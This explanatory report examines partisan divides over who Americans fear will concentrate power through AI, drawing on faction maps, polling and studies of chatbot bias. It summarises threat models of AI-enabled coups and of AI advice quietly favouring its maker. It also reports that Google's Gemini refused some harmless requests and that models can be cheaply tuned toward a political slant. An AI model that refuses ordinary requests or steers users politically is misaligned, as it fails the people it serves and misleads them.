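# Whom Americans Fear Will Concentrate Power Through AI: Partisan and Ideological Divisions

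## The actors people fear and the camps that fear them

Power concentration is a large and lasting shift of political, economic or cultural control to a small group. Many American politicians in both parties now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a shift. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Saunders writes that those who share this concern include the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, and the heads of several AI companies.

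Americans who fear that AI will concentrate power disagree about who would gain too much of it. Progressives, on the left of the Democratic Party, tend to name technology billionaires and the Trump administration. Conservatives tend to name politically biased AI companies, government regulators and China. Populists, who side with ordinary people against an elite, name the big technology firms regardless of their own party.

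### How AI could concentrate power

Anyone who runs a country or a large company today needs many other people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Because those people can refuse, resign or strike, power stays somewhat spread out. If AI systems could do their jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation. In the extreme case, an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes the state with AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's scenarios require AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when the report came out, and most also require armies and governments to use it.

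AI could also concentrate economic power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI did most of the work, a few managers could run projects of that size without convincing a large staff that the project was acceptable. Income would also shift from workers to the owners of capital. Elected governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the tax.

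Only a few frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can afford to build the most capable models, which limits who could benefit from all this. Forethought expects the group to shrink further as development costs rise, or if a government decides to centralise the work. A lab that automated its own research could also turn a small lead into a large one, because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next.

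Another fear is that AI will shape what people read and believe. 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to depend on AI advice that quietly favours the company behind it, either because the company trained it to or because nobody checked. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support but cannot be sure what it will need support for later. A divided public keeps the elite's options open, and cheaper persuasion lets it divide the public faster. When two elites alternate in power, the one in office may instead prefer a cohesive public, because a divided one is also easy for its rival to win over. Nobody has yet shown that real parties behave this way.

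AI may not concentrate power at all. It could turn out to be less capable in the areas that matter, competitors could catch up with the leader, or voters, civil society and the press could defend their influence in time. 80,000 Hours takes these possibilities seriously and still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

### Five feared actors

Technology owners and their firms have opponents in both parties. Progressives speak of a tech oligarchy, meaning a few very rich technology owners with both political and market power. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, speaks of "technofeudalism". *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article in the populist-right magazine The American Conservative, explains the term as the belief that wealthy tech interests will use AI to control and subjugate ordinary Americans. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on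 a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the amount of power building up in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

Progressives fear the Trump administration largely because they think it is merging with big tech firms. In *As the US Midterms Approach*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) describe a courtship between big tech and MAGA, Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Their main evidence is a December 2025 executive order telling federal officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. They see the order as a gift to industry lobbyists at consumers' expense.

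Another part of the worry would apply to any president. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes that governments take on extra powers in pandemics and security crises, and warns that these can become permanent without a procedure for giving them back. Amodei has tried to define limits on governments' use of AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and AI advice on strategy. He wants democracies to use AI for defence, but not in ways that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose.

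The regulatory state worries people for nearly the opposite reason. Many conservatives and investors expect AI rules to end in regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, bends the rules to its own advantage. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary inquiry that large AI companies must not be allowed to use speculative risks to establish a "government-protected cartel". Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, note that the Open Markets Institute, a group central to the left's antitrust movement, gave the same inquiry a very similar warning. Perault runs AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, so he has an interest in making the fear look widely shared, but the parliamentary report does cite the two organisations together.

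Conservatives use the term "woke AI" for AI systems that they believe companies have built to favour left-wing opinions. They fear a cultural kind of power, in which a few companies set the political assumptions of a tool that everybody uses. The policy writer Anton Leicht connects this fear to social media, writing in *AI & Jobs* that few on the right have forgotten the years when they felt that "woke" managers ruled the platforms.

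Americans who fear China usually describe AI as a race. They fear that the Chinese party-state will get the most powerful AI first and dominate the century. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country is in an "arms race" over AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The paper objects that this fear is now routinely used to argue against regulation of any kind.

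China is also an example of a government openly setting the politics of AI. Its rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that promotes overturning the socialist system. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) predicts that such rules will push Chinese users toward conformity. In the United States, it predicts that even a slant shared by nearly all chatbots would deepen the existing divide rather than move the country to one side, because the two parties' supporters already distrust each other so much. The paper did not test this prediction, but if it is right, woke AI is a weaker instrument of control than conservatives fear.

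### The camps

Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute keeps a regularly updated map of the groups that fight over AI policy. The 6 November 2026 edition, *The AI factions* (2026), lists six. The institute says it helps "progressive organizations", so this is a view from the left. Gage does not sort the factions by the actor they fear, but the stated beliefs of most of them suggest one.

| Faction | What it believes or does | Who belongs to it or pays for it | Likely feared actor |
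|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; one federal law should override state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Regulators, established firms that hide behind rules, China |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; frontier labs need binding rules now | Anthropic, its staff and other lab employees | Labs without binding rules, and the AI systems themselves |
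| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination are the main safety problem | Influential, but no campaign spending | Firms whose systems discriminate |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | The tech oligarchy and its allies in government |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech threatens children and communities | Republican voters who turned against data centres | Big Tech |
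| Pragmatists | They work on the text of bills | No campaign spending | None in particular |

The September edition of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, defines the AI Populists by the question of who has power, and every other faction by its answer to what AI is. Power concentration is therefore central to the Populists' politics, whereas AI Safety divides its attention between that and the fear that AI will escape human control altogether.

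The factions also use the same words for different things. "Safety" means preventing human extinction to one group, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) had already compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

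Populists joined the debate over AI fairly recently. In September 2023, Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the field into "doomsayers" worried about extinction, "reformers" worried about present harms such as biased policing, and "warriors" worried about national security and competition with China. Schneier already called the debate a contest over control and power, but did not include a camp of angry voters on either political side.

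The American Conservative describes the right from inside, which makes it a useful check on Gage. It finds three camps. The Skeptics, often religious or populist, fear job losses, harm to families and "a tiny and unaccountable elite". The techno-optimists, among them Andreessen and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, want AI developed quickly and see a cold war with China. The third camp is a business-minded middle that includes most elected Republicans. It usually sides with the optimists but makes minor concessions to the Skeptics, such as asking data centres (the large buildings of computers that AI runs on) to pay extra for electricity.

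The first two camps match Gage's MAGA Populists and Tech Right well enough. The third has no real counterpart in Gage's guide, a serious gap because this middle camp has most of the Republican votes in Congress. Gage's label "MAGA Populists" is also too narrow, since The American Conservative places two fairly conventional Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, among the Skeptics.

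The two accounts differ on where Alliance for a Better Future belongs. Gage treats it as a pro-AI ally of the Tech Right. The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn, who compares unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Perhaps the group spends its money alongside one camp while using the other's rhetoric. Either way, a faction's label is weak evidence of what any one member fears.

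### Splits inside each party

Party and ideology divide Americans differently. A party is a coalition that tries to win elections, and its members can hold quite different views about business, government and technology. When Pew Research Center (2026) sorted Americans by their political values, the five groups with mixed values made up a majority of the public. The groups with more consistent views were smaller but more active, so their views were heard more.

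Republicans have competing priorities on AI. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* lists four impulses on the right: small government, distrust of tech corporations, protection of American jobs, and supremacy over rival countries. Republicans who put small government first will oppose AI rules that those who put jobs first may demand. The NonZero Newsletter describes the division as an old quarrel between free-market libertarians and traditionalists who distrust rapid change, which got worse in 2024 when technology donors joined Trump's coalition.

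The dispute now involves the White House. Humans First, chaired by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, has organised protests against data centres and says it speaks for Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources close to the administration who say nobody in the group has any influence there, and critics accuse the group of being a front for the left. Some conservatives distrust the administration itself. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, published in the traditionalist conservative magazine Chronicles, attacks Vice President JD Vance for dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and for belonging, with Andreessen, to a private network of businessmen and political operatives. Progressives could make much of the same complaint.

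Some Democrats defend the industry. Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group tied to technology companies, published a report by the former Biden official Dave Vorland that blames the party's hostility to tech for its loss of working-class voters and young men. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, quotes the report's phrase for that hostility, "faculty lounge populism". The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others share the view. Labour unions are also divided. Gage reports that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while teachers' unions fund campaigns against the AI industry.

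Democrats in New York disagree about how strictly to limit data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, ordered a one-year pause on new ones, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had earlier wanted a three-year pause, toured the state to press Hochul to sign a stronger bill.

These splits make some unusual alliances possible. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Axios of plans to work with libertarian Republicans against AI-powered surveillance. On that issue, both fear the government and the companies that sell it data. Warren and Bannon opposed the same attempt to block state AI laws. Groups with similar outlooks can still clash. Sacks has repeatedly attacked AI safety advocates, although Leicht considers them perhaps the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's opponents.

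### Fear, danger and who should have the power instead

People often argue about three things at once here: who is feared, who is really dangerous, and who should hold the power instead.

People's fear of a government or company depends heavily on trust, which can change with an election or a scandal, but the danger depends on what that actor could do. Forethought expects the greatest coup risk to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. People of either party can hold these positions. So a group may be right that someone could abuse AI and still have chosen whom to fear for partisan reasons. It may also overlook the same danger on its own side.

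People who blame the same actor can also disagree about the remedy. Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Populists both want to "democratize AI", but Gage explains that the firm means open-source models with little regulation, while the populists mean public ownership and access. On the right, The American Conservative finds that the Skeptics and the optimists each include both supporters and opponents of government stakes in AI companies.

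Every remedy also gives somebody more power. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize control but easier for officials to do so. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI might want a strong federal agency to supervise it, but under the present administration, Trump would choose who runs that agency.

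## What surveys show about whom each party distrusts

In 2024, Republicans trusted the federal government to regulate AI less than Democrats did, but by early 2026 the reverse was true. Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in between, and much of the polling on government fits the obvious explanation that people distrust whatever the other party controls. That explanation doesn't account well for views of China and the big technology firms, which most people in both parties distrust.

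### Confidence in the federal government

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 with those from a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the share with little or no confidence. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

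| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| The US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same question. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of government than Democrats in 2024, but Democrats were 13 points more doubtful in 2026, a swing of 29 points. On companies, a 1-point gap became a 12-point gap in the opposite direction, a swing of 13 points. The overall figure for companies was 59% in both years, so the change is visible only when the results are split by party.

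Some of the movement on government came from a general loss of confidence. Suppose the change of president moved the two parties' doubts by the same amount, *p*, in opposite directions, and everyone's doubts also grew by *g*. Democrats' doubts rose by 20 points, so *g* + *p* = 20. Republicans' fell by 9, so *g* − *p* = −9. The general rise is then 5.5 points and the party effect 14.5. The same calculation for companies gives almost no general change (−0.5) and a party effect of 6.5. The two parties surely did not react equally strongly, but by this rough estimate the party effect was more than twice as large for government as for companies.

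Republicans were already the more trusting party two months into Trump's second term. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from 24 to 30 March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States "a lot" or "some" to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The wording differs from the confidence question, so the two sets of figures should not be read as a trend. Few people can have formed a view of the new administration's AI policy by then, which suggests that many were judging the president.

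In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI, though they disagreed sharply about the government. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults that month and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the Democrats' had risen from 31% in 2021.

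Later polls also found Republicans less doubtful than Democrats, though hardly enthusiastic. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents took that view, while Republicans were divided, even though their party held the White House.

### Technology companies and their friends in government

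Fox News has asked voters whether big government or big technology companies pose the greater threat to the country's future. In 2019, government led by 58% to 35%. In June 2026, Big Tech led by 52% to 47%. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes this as a 28-point reversal. The 2026 poll sampled 1,002 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3 points on each figure. Sampling error could explain Big Tech's 5-point lead, but the reversal is far too large for that. Some of Big Tech's rise may come from people who would not choose in 2019, when 7% named neither, compared with 1% in 2026.

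Most groups moved in the same direction. Republicans and independents were split in 2026, while very conservative voters still considered government the greater threat by 11 points. Chris Anderson, the Democrat on Fox's two-party polling team, thinks voters are asking whether the industry's fast growth has given too much power to organisations the public cannot hold to account. But voters chose between two broad, vague options, and someone who picked Big Tech may have been thinking of social media or children's phones.

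*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a larger and more recent survey of 2,980 Americans, conducted by the University of Southern California (USC) in October 2026. Asked about data centres, 71% did not trust big tech companies "at all" to do what is best for society, and 59% felt the same about the national government. Most Republicans also distrusted the companies, although they were slightly less negative than other Americans about both the companies and the government.

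Polls by groups with a stake in the result are harder to use, and two industry groups got nearly opposite answers. The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies, commissioned YouGov to interview 1,275 adults from 6 to 13 July 2026. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, 71% thought that Big Tech and its chief executives had too much power, 2% thought they had too little, and 68% wanted agencies to use existing antitrust laws against tech companies. Axios says the findings hold across political lines but gives no figures by party.

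TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, published a poll by Echelon Insights in April 2025. Half of voters supported antitrust efforts to break up large businesses in general, but only 25% of voters, and 9% of Republicans, supported "continuing Biden administration efforts" to break up American tech companies. People may dislike a firm's power and still not want to break it up, so the two polls do not strictly contradict each other. But TechNet's phrase contains a party cue, a politician's or party's name that can push people towards their own side's position. If respondents heard that phrase, some of the Republicans who did not support the efforts were probably reacting to Biden's name.

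The CBS News poll came closest to asking about power and AI together. It listed reasons why AI companies might encourage the use of AI and asked people which they believed. Big majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler. CBS did not report these answers by party.

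Opinions of companies have become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the country's most visible brands. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Meta, Nvidia, X and TikTok. It was 1 point for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, says that people had long seen Big Tech as progressive, and that the AI firms have all "shifted to the right" except Anthropic.

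Age may explain part of this. Axios points out that younger voters lean left and also worry more about AI taking entry-level jobs. If so, some of the Democrats' dislike of OpenAI has more to do with jobs than with Trump.

For the fear that companies and the president are too close, the main evidence is a Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters from 17 to 19 December 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of Big Tech, paid for it. The full results, in the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll*, include these:

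- 54% chose the statement that the Trump administration is "too close to Big Tech" and often puts the companies' interests first, 26% chose the opposite statement, and 20% were unsure.
- 49% thought that Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policy. Only 13% chose either workers or ordinary consumers and families.
- 61% thought tech companies have too much influence in Washington.
- 55% had little or no trust in the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 36% had a fair amount or a great deal.

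The group's press release, *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), called the 54% who agreed that the administration is too close to Big Tech an "overwhelming majority". Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) more soberly called them "a majority". The published results also aren't broken down by party, which is a bigger problem. Democrats and independents made up 62% of the sample, so the 54% could include no Republicans at all. The poll is good evidence that the progressive fear is common, but it doesn't show that the fear has spread to the right.

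### China and the European Union

In Pew's March 2025 survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. The parties differed more over the European Union, which 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted to do so. Anderson and Bishop note that Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than the United States.

The parties disagree more about how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026. Among Republicans, 54% said it was extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in developing AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Yet Democrats were more likely to believe that China is already ahead, by 43% to 30%. Some Democrats may think the United States is behind without considering it very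 important to lead. Many Republicans both fear China and want the United States to lead, a goal Democrats are less likely to share.

Concern about China also affects whom Americans would trust to run AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or above. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership of several countries, a partnership between government and business, no oversight, and none of the above.

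The researchers used a statistical model to see which attitudes went with which choice, holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes constant. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11%. It made no clear difference to support for either kind of partnership. People more concerned about China are thus somewhat more willing to entrust AI to the US government or to private companies, which many Americans distrust. The model did not include party, so we can't tell from it whether this pattern is stronger among Republicans.

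### Whom people would put in charge

Most Americans want somebody to oversee AI, but no proposed overseer has majority support. In the RAND survey, 78% rated monitoring of the most capable systems at least 6 out of 10. When asked who should run those systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted every option. The Little Tech poll gives some support for the second reading, since nearly half of its respondents trusted no institution to manage AI. Its choices included Congress, the Trump administration, state and local officials, and large and small businesses. Among RAND respondents who did pick an option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

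How a poll divides its answer options can change which one ranks first. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government, but they were split among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). As a result, the tech industry ranked first with 28%.

For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry led with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, and AI companies and an international body with 21% each. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list. Independent experts are an attractive answer partly because respondents did not have to say who would appoint them.

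An experiment from December 2025 avoids some of these problems by making people choose between whole proposals. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed people in seven countries pairs of invented plans for regulating AI. The plans varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. American respondents preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across all seven countries, whether a plan favoured safety or innovation mattered about four times as much as who would be in charge.

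The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 trusted neither political party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 on each side said neither was. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

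### Does each party distrust whatever the other controls?

Pew's figures on government are consistent with people distrusting whatever the other party controls. Confidence rose among supporters of the party that won the presidency and fell among supporters of the party that lost it. Party had a smaller effect on views of companies, which do not change hands at elections, but it still had some, perhaps because some of their leaders had moved closer to Trump. OpenAI's reputation changed in the same way.

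The theory explains the change in distrust better than it explains the level. 54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Winning the presidency seems to reduce distrust among a party's supporters but still leave most of them distrustful.

Fox's reversal is also hard to explain this way, because Trump was president in both 2019 and 2026, yet voters in most groups became more afraid of Big Tech relative to government. If people simply feared what the other side controlled, Republicans would also have picked Big Tech by a wide margin in 2026. Instead, they split, and very conservative voters continued to fear the government even though their own side ran it, so their distrust seems to be a matter of principle. Fear of China doesn't fit the explanation either, because American elections don't change who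 runs China.

Another explanation is that people are reacting to policy. The Next Web, a technology news site, suggested that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce coherent AI rules. That could well explain some of the Democrats' loss of confidence. A junior-high teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that the administration was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". But Republicans became more confident despite the same lack of rules. A preference for fewer rules does not easily explain this, since 61% of Republicans told Navigator they want more regulation.

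None of this proves that the change of president caused the swing. Pew compares each party's totals across years, which does not show how any individual's answer changed. The parties' membership may also have changed, since a Republican who came to distrust the government under Trump might have stopped identifying as a Republican.

However, party switching cannot fully explain these changes. If nobody had changed their mind about the government, 23 of every 100 Republicans, all of them without confidence in the government, would have had to leave the party to lower its figure from 70% to 61%. The Democrats would have needed 77 newcomers without confidence in the government for every 100 existing members to raise their figure from 54% to 74%. Neither party's membership changed that much in two years, so many people must have changed their minds.

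It is harder to establish why they did so. Between the two surveys, the president changed, AI systems became much more capable, companies planned data centres in many more places, and technology executives appeared at Trump's side. Two surveys are not enough to separate the effects of these events.

Interviewing the same people before and after a change of president would provide much better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania does re-interview the same people. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one wave of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and another of 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. Trump was president throughout, so the survey could not measure the effect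 of a change of president.

In the first wave, partisans disagreed more about which politician would handle AI regulation better than about whether the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of both parties, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. By comparison, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans agreed that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap among the eight issues Annenberg tested; on immigration, inflation and the economy, it was 75 or 76 points. The second AI question named politicians, but it also asked about something different, so the names alone may not account for the extra 41 points.

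Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, as Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and every survey of trust in government described here came before that. The change will be a partial test of whether trust depends on which party controls the government. If it does, Democrats should regain some confidence once the new Congress sits, and Republicans should lose some. Because Trump remains president, pollsters would learn more by asking about Congress and the White House separately than by asking about "the government".

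### Distrust of regulators and fear of power

Pew's question about trust in the government to regulate AI does not separate fear of abuse from other reasons for distrust. A person may lack confidence in the government because they think Congress is slow, officials do not understand the technology, lobbyists write the rules, or the president might use AI against opponents. Only the last reason is plainly a fear of concentrated power in the state, and the third is closer to a fear of companies.

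Democrats' other answers suggest that many of them expect too little regulation. They have the least confidence in the government as a regulator, but are also the most likely to want it to do more:

| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little | 58% | 80% | 22 |
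| Navigator, October | Wants more regulation | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| USC, October | Government is doing too little | 68% | 86% | 18 |

People who mainly feared that the state would misuse AI might be expected to hesitate before giving it more authority. Some Democrats may hesitate and want tight limits on any new agency, but the pollsters did not ask. Most Republicans in the table also want more regulation, which complicates the picture of them as opponents of it. Independents' views are less clear because Annenberg published two figures for them on this question in its first wave, 72% in its article and 61% in the full results, which also count people who gave no party as independents.

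Questions about data centres are also a poor substitute for questions about power. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports an August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked opponents to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% the effect on their quality of life.

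The exit polls in November had the same limitation. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most Republicans opposed a new one in their area. Other polls suggested the issue mattered little to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called data centres the country's most important issue. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal put AI last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%.

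These results are compatible, because a voter can consider several issues major but only one the most important. Sponsors can choose the question that suits them. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, released a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

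Reason thinks that voters' main objection to data centres is the cost of electricity. But Buchanan also heard concerns closer to a fear of power in focus groups, where some people wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance or help technology companies collect more of their personal information.

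## Biased chatbots and the federal order against "woke AI"

The conservative fear of woke AI depends partly on the idea that the people who work at the leading AI companies have the same politics. In an interview reported by UnHerd (2024), Marc Andreessen said that AI companies "were born woke". He argued that political control of AI would be at least a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, because AI will become "the control layer for everything", including schools, health care and government.

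Chatbots do not have much influence yet. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, reports that nearly half of Americans occasionally used AI for news, but few used it directly to understand politics. Some research suggests that chatbots can change people's views on policy, though nobody knows yet whether they do so more than television or newspapers.

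### Google's Gemini images

The best-known example of "woke AI" is from February 2024, when Google had just given its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Gemini produced historically inaccurate images with people of various ethnicities, often leaving white people out. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February. The White House later complained that the model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

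A day later, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), calling the results "embarrassing and wrong". Because Google had users all over the world, it had adjusted the feature to show a range of people for requests such as a picture of football players. It had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

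The White House says Google trained the model to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google admits that it aimed for diversity but says it never wanted the model to depict history inaccurately. Either way, a decision inside one company changed what its users saw, and users learned why only after the pictures caused a scandal.

Adjustments of this kind are also less popular than other safeguards. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. People in both countries most strongly supported adjusting AI systems to make them accurate and safe, and were less supportive of adjustments to correct bias or promote a better society.

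### How a company can tilt a model

A company can introduce a political slant into a chatbot at any of three stages. The large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot first learns from an enormous collection of text, which the company chooses. Workers then score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users often can't see.

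Giving a chatbot a political bias may not take much effort. Mind Matters (2024) describes experiments in which the researcher David Rozado gave chatbots extra training on politically slanted material. He could move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and a small amount of data.

The same methods can make a model more balanced. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards Claude for answers that don't reveal whether the speaker is conservative or liberal. Claude's system prompt also tells it not to offer unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic says the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

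A slant can also be unintentional. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests several causes. Models learn to follow expert consensus, which on climate change or vaccines tends to sound liberal in America. They also learn from text written around the world, including in countries where even conservatives support public health care. Training against bigotry may steer them away from ordinary conservative opinions that often appear beside it online. The essay lists the liberal politics of AI companies' staff as a weaker cause. These are one writer's informed guesses, but if they are right, a rule against deliberate bias would not address most of the causes.

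### How far chatbots lean

In the largest study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. On 18 of the questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answer. The researchers mostly chose questions about values, which facts alone can't settle, so they doubt that people were mistaking accurate information for bias.

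Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Google achieved this result after suffering the worst embarrassment of 2024, so a company that wants a more balanced chatbot can probably build one.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. This time, people rated Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher marks to answers they thought had no slant. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta and to Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, on matters he says are unrelated to this research.

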